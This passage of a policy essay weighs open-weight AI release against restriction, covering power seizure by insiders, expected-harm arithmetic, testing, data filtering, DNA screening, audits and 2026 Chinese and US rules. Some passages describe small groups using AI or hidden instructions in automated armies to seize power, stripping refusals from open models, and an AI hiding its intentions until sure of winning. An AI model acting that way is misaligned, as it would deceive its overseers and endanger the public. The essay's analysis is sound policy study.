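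They also think the worst of these people are the hardest to detect. A malevolent person with self-control has no reason to see a therapist and usually avoids prison, so researchers rarely study him. Many dictators passed themselves off as selfless visionaries. If they are right, outsiders are unlikely to recognise such a person at the head of an AI company from how he talks about humanity.

Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen long-term risks "fairly weak". They note that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also consider some autocratic leaders relatively benevolent, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. This supports the view that a ruler's character matters most when nobody can stop him. It doesn't show how many AI executives are malevolent, and all of these leaders governed countries.

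A company leader would need some way to turn a model into political power. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials who will carry out their orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this dependence would end if AI loyal to the dictator could perform the key functions of the state. It also warns that insiders could hide instructions in the AI that runs an automated army, or that hackers could take it over. It refers readers to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who study whether a small group could use AI to seize power.

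*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a more specific route. A company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model while it is still inside the company, and with nobody overseeing them, they begin to use it to gather power. This takes only a handful of people, whereas an ordinary coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or inform on the others.

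This scenario is hypothetical and has no probability assigned to it, and automated armies are a danger only if governments build them. But if a coup did begin this way, publishing the model several months later would be too late to stop it. Publishing it on the day training finished would remove most of the plotters' head start, but would also leave no time to test the model for danger. An older open model might still help outsiders, for example by letting officials search military software for hidden instructions. Nobody knows how well that would work against people with a newer model.

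Open weights could also help an ambitious general plan a coup. A closed developer can train its model to refuse to help, and may notice what a customer is planning. A general who runs downloaded weights in his own data centre faces neither obstacle. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that a "rogue human" using AI could do serious damage long before AI could do it alone. The general fits that description, although they were mostly worried about industry leaders who use technology to accumulate wealth and power.

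The leaders of closed companies recognise part of this danger. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes scenarios in which an autocrat seizes power over AI and others in which everyone loses control of it.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In the essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg argued that no single superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things and it would have to favour some of them. He therefore wanted many systems with different aims that would compete and check each other. He thought control of AI would be most at risk if leading laboratories trained powerful models and kept them for themselves.

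His argument about values is a good one because it doesn't depend on anyone being wicked. Even a kind and competent holder would have to impose some people's preferences on others. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, by a researcher who works on AI safety, makes a similar point about American presidents, who haven't all been saints or geniuses. The post credits the country's success to checks and balances, and concludes that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence.

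But a balance of power requires roughly equal capabilities. Brockman included this condition in March 2016, when he suggested telling a journalist that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. Zuckerberg recognizes it too, and describes an AI that improves itself until it gets a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity. Running on a fraction of the world's computers, it could then have more capability than everyone else combined.

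His solution is for Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies to build enough computing power to keep up with self-improving AI while devoting most of it to ordinary people's goals. That amounts to a promise by these companies about how they will use their computing power, and publishing weights wouldn't make them keep it. Most people would get superintelligence as a personal agent from a company such as Meta. They could do much more than before, but they would still depend on that company. His only promise about open weights was that Meta would resume releasing "some open source models".

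He also wants governments to see new models early, and perhaps to have a head start in using them. He expects the police and armed forces to have more computing power than criminals. This may be sensible for fighting crime, but a bad government would have the same advantage over its citizens, so his balance would still depend on who governs.

Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, observes that Zuckerberg's proposals match Meta's commercial interests. The proposals include faster approval of data centres, continued limits on chip exports, which hold back Meta's Chinese rivals, and legal protection for training on other companies' outputs. Closed developers, in turn, would gain from restrictions on open competitors. These interests don't show that either side's arguments are wrong. But a company that publishes weights because it is profitable may stop when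 it no longer is, and Zuckerberg's promise to "resume" implies that Meta had already stopped. People could keep using the weights they had but couldn't rely on getting newer ones.

### Weights without computing power

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander is reassured that most people who download a model can't turn it into a better one. The same limitation makes release less likely to disperse power, because downloaders who can't keep up with the large developers are poorly placed to check them.

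In 2023 Howard hoped that volunteers would train models by pooling their graphics cards, because the world's gaming computers had more capacity than its AI computers. In 2026, however, the best open models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, not from volunteers. Windows on Theory contrasts AI with the personal computers of the 1970s, which spread power because they got small and cheap. AI systems are getting larger and more expensive, so the post warns that power could concentrate by default, though it says people can still choose otherwise.

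Computing power also matters for using a finished model. Suppose one copy of a model needs ten processors, a company has a million, and a university has a hundred. If both have the weights, the university can run ten copies at once and the company can run 100,000. Open release gives them the same model, but the company can still run 10,000 times as many copies and use some of them to build the next model.

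By the same reasoning, large companies and governments will benefit more from a shared model than everyone else. Zuckerberg supports keeping advanced chips from China, a policy that makes sense only if computing power remains an advantage when good models are free.

Large developers also keep their newest models to themselves before selling them. Open models are months behind the closed models on sale, and further behind the ones companies haven't released. A developer that misused a model before selling it would face people who had only older models.

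Open release disperses some kinds of power. *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares people with open models to free yeomen, who owned their land, and the customers of closed services to serfs. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access overnight, which can't happen to someone who has the weights and a machine to run them on. Competition from open models can also push down prices, and smaller companies can build on a good model instead of starting from nothing. These effects limit what a developer can do to its customers, but they do much less to limit what it could do to a country.

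Open release can spread power between countries while concentrating it within some of them. A country that couldn't train a leading model can download one, which makes it less dependent on America or China. But if that country is a police state with a large data centre, its rulers can run thousands of copies to watch people who can each run one or two at most.

### Comparing a few large holders with many small ones

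A rough calculation shows what release would have to achieve. Suppose ten people control the leading closed models and each has a 30% chance of being unfit, which was the share of domineering power-seekers in the earlier invented example. On average, three would be unfit. Let H₁ be the average harm each unfit holder does if nobody else has a comparable model, and H₂ the average harm each does if everybody has one.

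Suppose too that ten million people would have the model after release and that one in 10,000 of them is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious users, each of whom does an average harm h. The expected harm is

restriction: 3 × H₁

release: 3 × H₂ + 1,000 × h

Release is therefore better only if

3 × (H₁ − H₂) > 1,000 × h

Unfit holders keep their models and data centres after release, so only the reduction in the harm they do counts in its favour. Suppose each of the three holders does 1,000 times as much harm as each of the 1,000 malicious users. Under restriction, the holders do 3,000 units of harm. If release reduces that by 10%, the holders do 2,700 units and the users add 1,000, so total harm rises to 3,700. Comparing 3 × H₁ with 1,000 × h would wrongly favour release here, because it assumes that release eliminates the holders' harm.

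The table gives the reduction that release must achieve to break even.

| Harm by one unfit holder, compared with one malicious user | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much | Impossible, since it would exceed 100% |
| 1,000 times | 33% |
| 10,000 times | 3.3% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.03% |

h is an average that includes the many malicious users who achieve nothing. If one of the 1,000 started an epidemic that killed a million people and the rest did no harm, h would be 1,000 deaths. Release would then have to prevent more than 333,000 deaths for each unfit holder.

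The strongest case for release is in the last row. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might be a million times worse than what an average malicious user does, so even a tiny reduction in its harm would be enough to justify release. But release would not reduce that harm at all if the dictator's newer models and larger data centres made the public's models useless against him.

The calculation also assumes that restriction keeps the model from every malicious user. If a gatekeeper misses 20% of them and they do as much harm as they would with open weights, release adds 800 × h instead of 1,000 × h. If a comparable open model is already available, the marginal risk of another release is very small, but so is its marginal benefit in restraining the large holders.

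Ten exclusive holders may also restrain one another. If their chances of being unfit are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one is unfit but only about a 5% chance that most are. Seven decent companies might restrain three bad ones over several years, but not if one of the bad ones could take control of an army in a weekend. The chances may not be independent either, since the same investors and competition help select all ten.

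Finally, H₂ could be larger than H₁. The Platformer column takes its title from the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one family's near-monopoly on dragons keeps a brutal peace until the family splits and both sides use their dragons in a ruinous civil war. The example is fictional, and the column also calls concentrated AI power "terrifying", but real rulers do sometimes attack first when they expect to face armed rivals. If open release provoked such attacks, it would be worse than restriction, however few malicious users there were.

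### Which of these quantities anyone has measured

| Quantity | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Number of large holders | Outsiders can count the companies, but can't always tell who controls them |
| Share of holders who are unfit | Studies of narcissism and cheating, mostly among students and managers |
| Number of people with the model | Download counts, which include many people who never run it |
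| Share of users who are malicious | Expert guesses for bioterrorism, which are far below one in 10,000 |
| Harm per malicious user (h) | Tests of uplift and records of some crimes, but no total |
| Harm per unfit holder acting alone (H₁) | Histories of dictators, none of whom had advanced AI |
| Reduction in that harm from release (H₁ − H₂) | None |

The last row matters most for Howard's and Zuckerberg's arguments. Their reasons to fear concentrated power concern H₁, but the case for open weights depends on a large difference between H₁ and H₂. The computing gap suggests that this difference may be small in the situation people fear most, where one holder has a newer model and far more machines than anyone else.

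Researchers could measure a milder version of this restraint by checking whether closed developers cut prices, loosen their terms or back down in disputes with customers after a rival publishes comparable weights. The falling share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter in 2026 may be an early sign of such pressure, although cheaper rivals could have caused it without publishing their weights. Such a study would show whether release restrains a company that wants to keep its customers, but would provide little evidence about whether it restrains an executive who no longer needs customers.

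## Arrangements between release to all and control by a few

The previous section compared ten people holding the leading models with everybody holding them. Several writers reject the idea that these are the only options. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, describe one camp that would leave powerful AI to a few companies and another that would let open models spread without adequate safety checks. They think both camps have legitimate fears, but they find both answers unacceptable. Konwinski wants a well-funded "research commons" in place of "openness at all costs". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be controlled.

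They are right that AI policy as a whole isn't a binary choice, but the choice is binary for any single model. A developer either has published the weights or hasn't, and it can't take them back once it has. Compromise is possible on which models developers publish, how long they wait, what they leave out, and who oversees the models they keep.

### Testing models instead of people

In the statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei makes three proposals. Two of them, ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cracking down on large-scale distillation, mostly address his greater fear that an authoritarian government will build better AI than America's and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. A rule on open weights wouldn't affect such a government, because it could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. The third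 proposal, mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, addresses his lesser fear that hackers or terrorists will misuse a model.

Under a testing rule, a developer may publish a model if tests of what it can do place it below an agreed level of danger. Nobody has to decide whether a user is a good person, so premise 3, that no one can reliably pick out the good actors, stops mattering for most models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a sensible threshold would not restrict the small ones.

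Open and closed models can be given the same tests, but Tse and colleagues recommend that precautions begin at a lower level of ability for open models, because users can remove their refusals. If a closed service blocks nine out of ten harmful requests, an open model with identical abilities would help with ten times as many. They also point out that nobody has yet worked out thresholds specifically for open weights.

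It would be better to test an open model with its safeguards stripped out, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, than to check the safeguards, since anyone can remove them. Some people think checking them is pointless for that reason. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. This reply is weak, because a closed developer can watch for both and an open one can't. MacCarthy also reports that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. Testing the stripped model would show whether such answers work.

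But good tests take time. Hong's laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, while the American government gets at most 30 days with a model before release under its voluntary programme. A model that passes may also become more dangerous later if somebody finds a better way to use it, and by then the developer of an open model can do nothing about it. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global, so China would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too.

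### Giving defenders a head start

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that one attack with advanced AI could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she thinks that trying to keep dangerous abilities from attackers indefinitely would fail and damage freedom. Training the best model in the world costs more every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner says that something that needed a world-class data centre can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years.

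She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would get worse at stopping them.

Toner would instead use the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the time between the best models gaining a dangerous ability and everyone getting it. During that time, governments and companies could improve the security of power stations, stockpile protective equipment, look for outbreaks and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected when a given ability has spread to a given extent. In the previous section's calculation, that means lowering h, the average harm per malicious user, without reducing the number of users.

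This responds to premise 2. If restriction only has to last until defences are ready, a gatekeeper doesn't need to pick out good actors forever. The approach works only if the buffer is long enough.

The lag might be long enough for defending against hacking. AISI puts it at four to seven months, and Tuskira estimates that a fix takes three to five, so defenders would be a month late at worst and have four months to spare at best. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the same lag in urging America to develop safer open models. The outlook for biology seems much worse. The vaccine programme imagined in an earlier section took 18 months, so a lag of three to eight months would leave people unprotected for 10 to 15 months.

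Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting longer before they publish, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities so that work on defences starts sooner. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices produce known germs. Hong's trial that summer found no clear benefit to novices, so Toner may have been early, but starting on defences too early is less harmful than starting too late.

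Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American companies publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, antitrust law would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation. The schedule would help businesses plan, but evaluators would need the power to override it, because delay alone does not make a model that could help someone start an epidemic safe to release unless somebody builds a defence in the meantime.

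Toner admits her approach may not be enough if AI advances very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes models people already have much better at hacking. It also works only if everyone who could publish a comparable model waits, and if defenders use the time well.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer could also publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then attacked the models by training them further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. Filtering didn't weaken their other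 abilities.

Filtering a subject out of the training data is a much better safeguard than training the model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal, but a filtered model has to be taught the subject. Filtering addresses premise 1 directly, because bad actors can have the model without getting the help they want, and no gatekeeper has to judge them.

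But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool, so an attacker who has the right documents may get around the filter. The experiment also used models more than 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a larger model might work out some of the missing material from the data that remains.

Hacking skills are harder to filter out than virology. A developer can remove much of the virology and still have an excellent programming assistant, but the skills needed to find a flaw and break in overlap heavily with those needed to find and repair it. Removing them would also take a tool away from defenders.

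In his statement, Amodei cites research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open models safer, though he gives no results. Modular training is meant to confine some kinds of knowledge to one part of a network, so that a developer can leave that part out. If it worked, a company could publish most of a model and offer the complete version to vetted biologists. The company would still hold the complete version, so this would not address premise 4.

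### Guarding the physical steps

Someone who learns from a model how to make a virus still needs the DNA, which many laboratories buy from companies that make it to order. Before shipping an order, these companies can compare it with the sequences of dangerous germs and check who the customer is. Toner lists this screening among the possible defences and points to the rules in President Biden's 2023 AI order. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, so screening may need a firmer legal basis than an executive order.

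Physical controls can put back a step that AI has removed. In the earlier model of weak and strong attackers, adding a fifth step cut the number of successful weak attackers from 100 to 10, but the number of successful strong ones only from 66 to 59. Screening DNA orders would therefore work best against the amateurs whom open release might help, and much less well against a state laboratory that can make its own DNA.

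Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controls on nuclear weapons have been somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Biology may not have as good a bottleneck. Amodei fears that widely available materials will be enough to make a weapon, and an attacker could order from a company in a country that doesn't screen orders. Hacking has no comparable bottleneck except the computers that run the largest models.

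A DNA company also has to decide which customers to trust, so premise 3 applies here too. But the problem is easier because far fewer people order DNA than use language models, and most orders don't resemble a dangerous germ. Staff therefore have time to call a university about the few that do.

### Checks on the people who hold closed models

None of this restrains the companies themselves. According to Premise 4, the people who control closed models are likely to be unfit, and Hume advised designing powers as if whoever holds them were unfit. Outside auditors are one way to do that.

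Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the most detailed American proposal, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in June. The draft covers companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have to publish a safety plan for catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Every six months, they would also have to hire licensed auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems. The draft would also protect employees who report wrongdoing.

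Auditors with full access could catch things that no outsider can now see. But the companies would hire the auditors who judge them, and could hire different ones next time. Six months is also long enough for a company to train a model and use it internally between audits. The draft requires companies to disclose risks before they release a model, but in the most worrying scenario from the previous section, a few insiders misuse a model that hasn't been released yet.

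The fines would be small relative to the largest companies' revenue. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $365 million, which is 73% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but less than 1% for one that takes in $50 billion. Auditors' reports might matter more if they reached people who could remove the chief executive.

At most companies those people are the board. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Toner, one of the directors who removed him, lost her seat. A board's legal power to dismiss someone has little effect if the staff and investors will not accept the decision.

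Asawa and Gonzalez think outside checks are weak because private laboratories decide which evaluators get access, what they may examine and how much they may publish. As a result, policymakers have to rely on the companies they are trying to regulate. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that even when governments kept nuclear weapons secret, enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and argue with officials. They want well-funded, non-profit institutions whose researchers can study the weights and inner workings of leading models under secure conditions, without every model becoming public. They compare this to medicine, where companies develop drugs but regulators and outside researchers help judge them.

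Konwinski's research commons would go further and do its own work at the frontier, with public and philanthropic money. As an example of what he dislikes about the present system, he cites an Anthropic policy that could silently make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. The episode shows that criticism can restrain a company, but only once people find out what it is doing.

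Shared access is a good response to premise 4 because it gives more people the knowledge to challenge a company without arming everyone. Someone still has to choose the researchers, but choosing a few hundred is much easier than screening a million strangers. Funding is a harder problem. Konwinski says training a frontier model costs billions, and concedes that even a well-resourced commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. Asawa and Gonzalez admit that their proposal may give readers déjà vu, because AI companies began with similar aims and then needed investors. To avoid relying on investors, they want governments, industry and philanthropists to support the new institutions permanently. Any funder can threaten to stop paying, so each institution would need several funders who rarely agree.

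### Chinese and American rules at the end of 2026

China's rules matter most for open models, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the draft would prohibit exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The prohibited technologies include certain tools for generating malicious code, and models trained on what China classifies as its "core data".

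*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that a company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if the model had at least two trillion weights, or if it ranked among the world's leading models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the last condition means ranking in the top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion weights, would need a licence because of its size alone.

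The draft might still do little to stop open release. The commerce ministry proposes automatic licences for open-source technology, and a spokesperson promised immediate clearance on filing. The analyst Alex Colville said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. Companies could also keep selling access to their models through websites and apps without a licence. If the final rules made it hard to publish weights but easy to sell a service, they would push Chinese developers towards services, where developers can monitor use.

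The consultation closed on 15 November. There is no report of a final list by early December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed. One part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before transferring the listed technologies abroad, which includes licensing weights for use overseas. Akin says it is unsettled which activities they must register. The requirement did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

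Chinese companies have meanwhile become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to attack computers. The proposed ban may be part of the reason, but not all of it, since Z.ai was already warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. It is also unclear whether a determined hacker could undo the reductions by retraining the models.

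American policy treats open models more leniently than closed ones. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finished the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials told AI companies on 4 August that open-weight models would be exempt, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

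This is backwards if the purpose is to prevent misuse. Early testing matters more for an open model, because its developer can't correct a mistake after release as a closed developer can. The administration could reply that Chinese companies would be unlikely to volunteer their models, and that it wants American open models to spread. Its testing centre, CAISI, does examine Chinese open models, but only after their public release.

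Congress has considered several bills, none of which was law when these reports appeared. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says that Obernolte and Trahan's proposal, a draft for comment, would limit states' power to regulate how companies develop frontier models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress on 1 September, would promote American open models and have the government publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes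 the act similarly.

### Copies that no government can reach

A kill switch works on a model in a company's data centre, but not on a file that people have copied to their own machines in dozens of countries. Nobody has a list of those people, every copy works as well as the original, and governments can enforce a law only against people they can find and punish. China's draft seems to accept this, since according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer it leaves out technology that has already become public through open-source release.

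MacCarthy thinks people give up on enforcement too easily. Most users get open models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all these companies. He notes that gun bans have made many countries safer, though they face the same objection as a ban on open models, that only bad actors would ignore them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks export controls can still work after a model is published, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

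Such a ban would keep a dangerous model from many casual misusers, which could matter a lot for fraud or sexual imagery. The comparison with guns fails because nobody can copy a gun for free. Controlling access to rented computers works well only for the largest models, since a person who can't run this year's dangerous model at home might be able to run a smaller equivalent next year.

A rule in one country also leaves developers in other countries free to publish. In the earlier example of five developers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly publishing a harmful model, a country that stops three of them cuts the chance that at least one publishes from 41% to 19%. If one of the remaining two does publish, people in that country can still download the model.

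The rule might also reduce the influence of a country that adopts it. Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in America probably wouldn't slow China and would shift the world towards Chinese models. MacCarthy proposes that America and China cooperate against dangers that threaten both, and Amodei hopes they will do so against biological weapons. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by Americans and Chinese on whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by people who work for neither. A joint rule would cover most of the leading developers, but not the copies of models that people already have.

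### Waiting for a first disaster

Alexander expects open-weight AI to end in a ban, but he doesn't want to campaign for one yet. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public is much more willing to react to a disaster than to prepare for one, so anyone who asks for restrictions beforehand will lose a lot of goodwill and probably fail, especially against companies as powerful as those that signed the July letter. He would press for early action only when acting after the first warning would be too late.

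He thinks an AI takeover meets this condition, because a clever enough machine would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. Criminals who hack with open models don't meet it. They might do billions of dollars of damage, and he expects the government would then panic and ban the models. Until then, he would state his prediction honestly and let the supporters of open weights try to prove him wrong. He thinks they deserve that chance, since open models could leave people much freer.

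Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have already used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. These attacks were nothing like the disaster Alexander has in mind, so they don't test his prediction. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence that politicians react, since it prompted the kill-switch bill. But the White House exempted open models from its tests less than two weeks after that bill appeared, so a frightening incident doesn't always produce a response that matches the danger. The models that Hugging Face and OpenAI identified as carrying out the break-in were closed, which may be why the exemption survived.

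Alexander says the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that there may be no small attack first to serve as a warning. Even if there is one, it may come too late to protect people. Suppose someone downloads a model in January and kills two people with its help in October, and the government bans new releases the next day. By then, developers have published nine more months of better models, and anyone may have copies. Attackers could still use those models after the ban. Alexander's plan works if models improve slowly, because the newer models would be only slightly more dangerous than the one used in the attack. But if they improve as fast as he fears, the models already released could make a much worse attack possible.

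His plan is therefore reasonable for hacking but too risky for biology, unless governments use the waiting time to screen DNA orders and prepare vaccines. They could do both without banning any models or persuading the companies that publish them.
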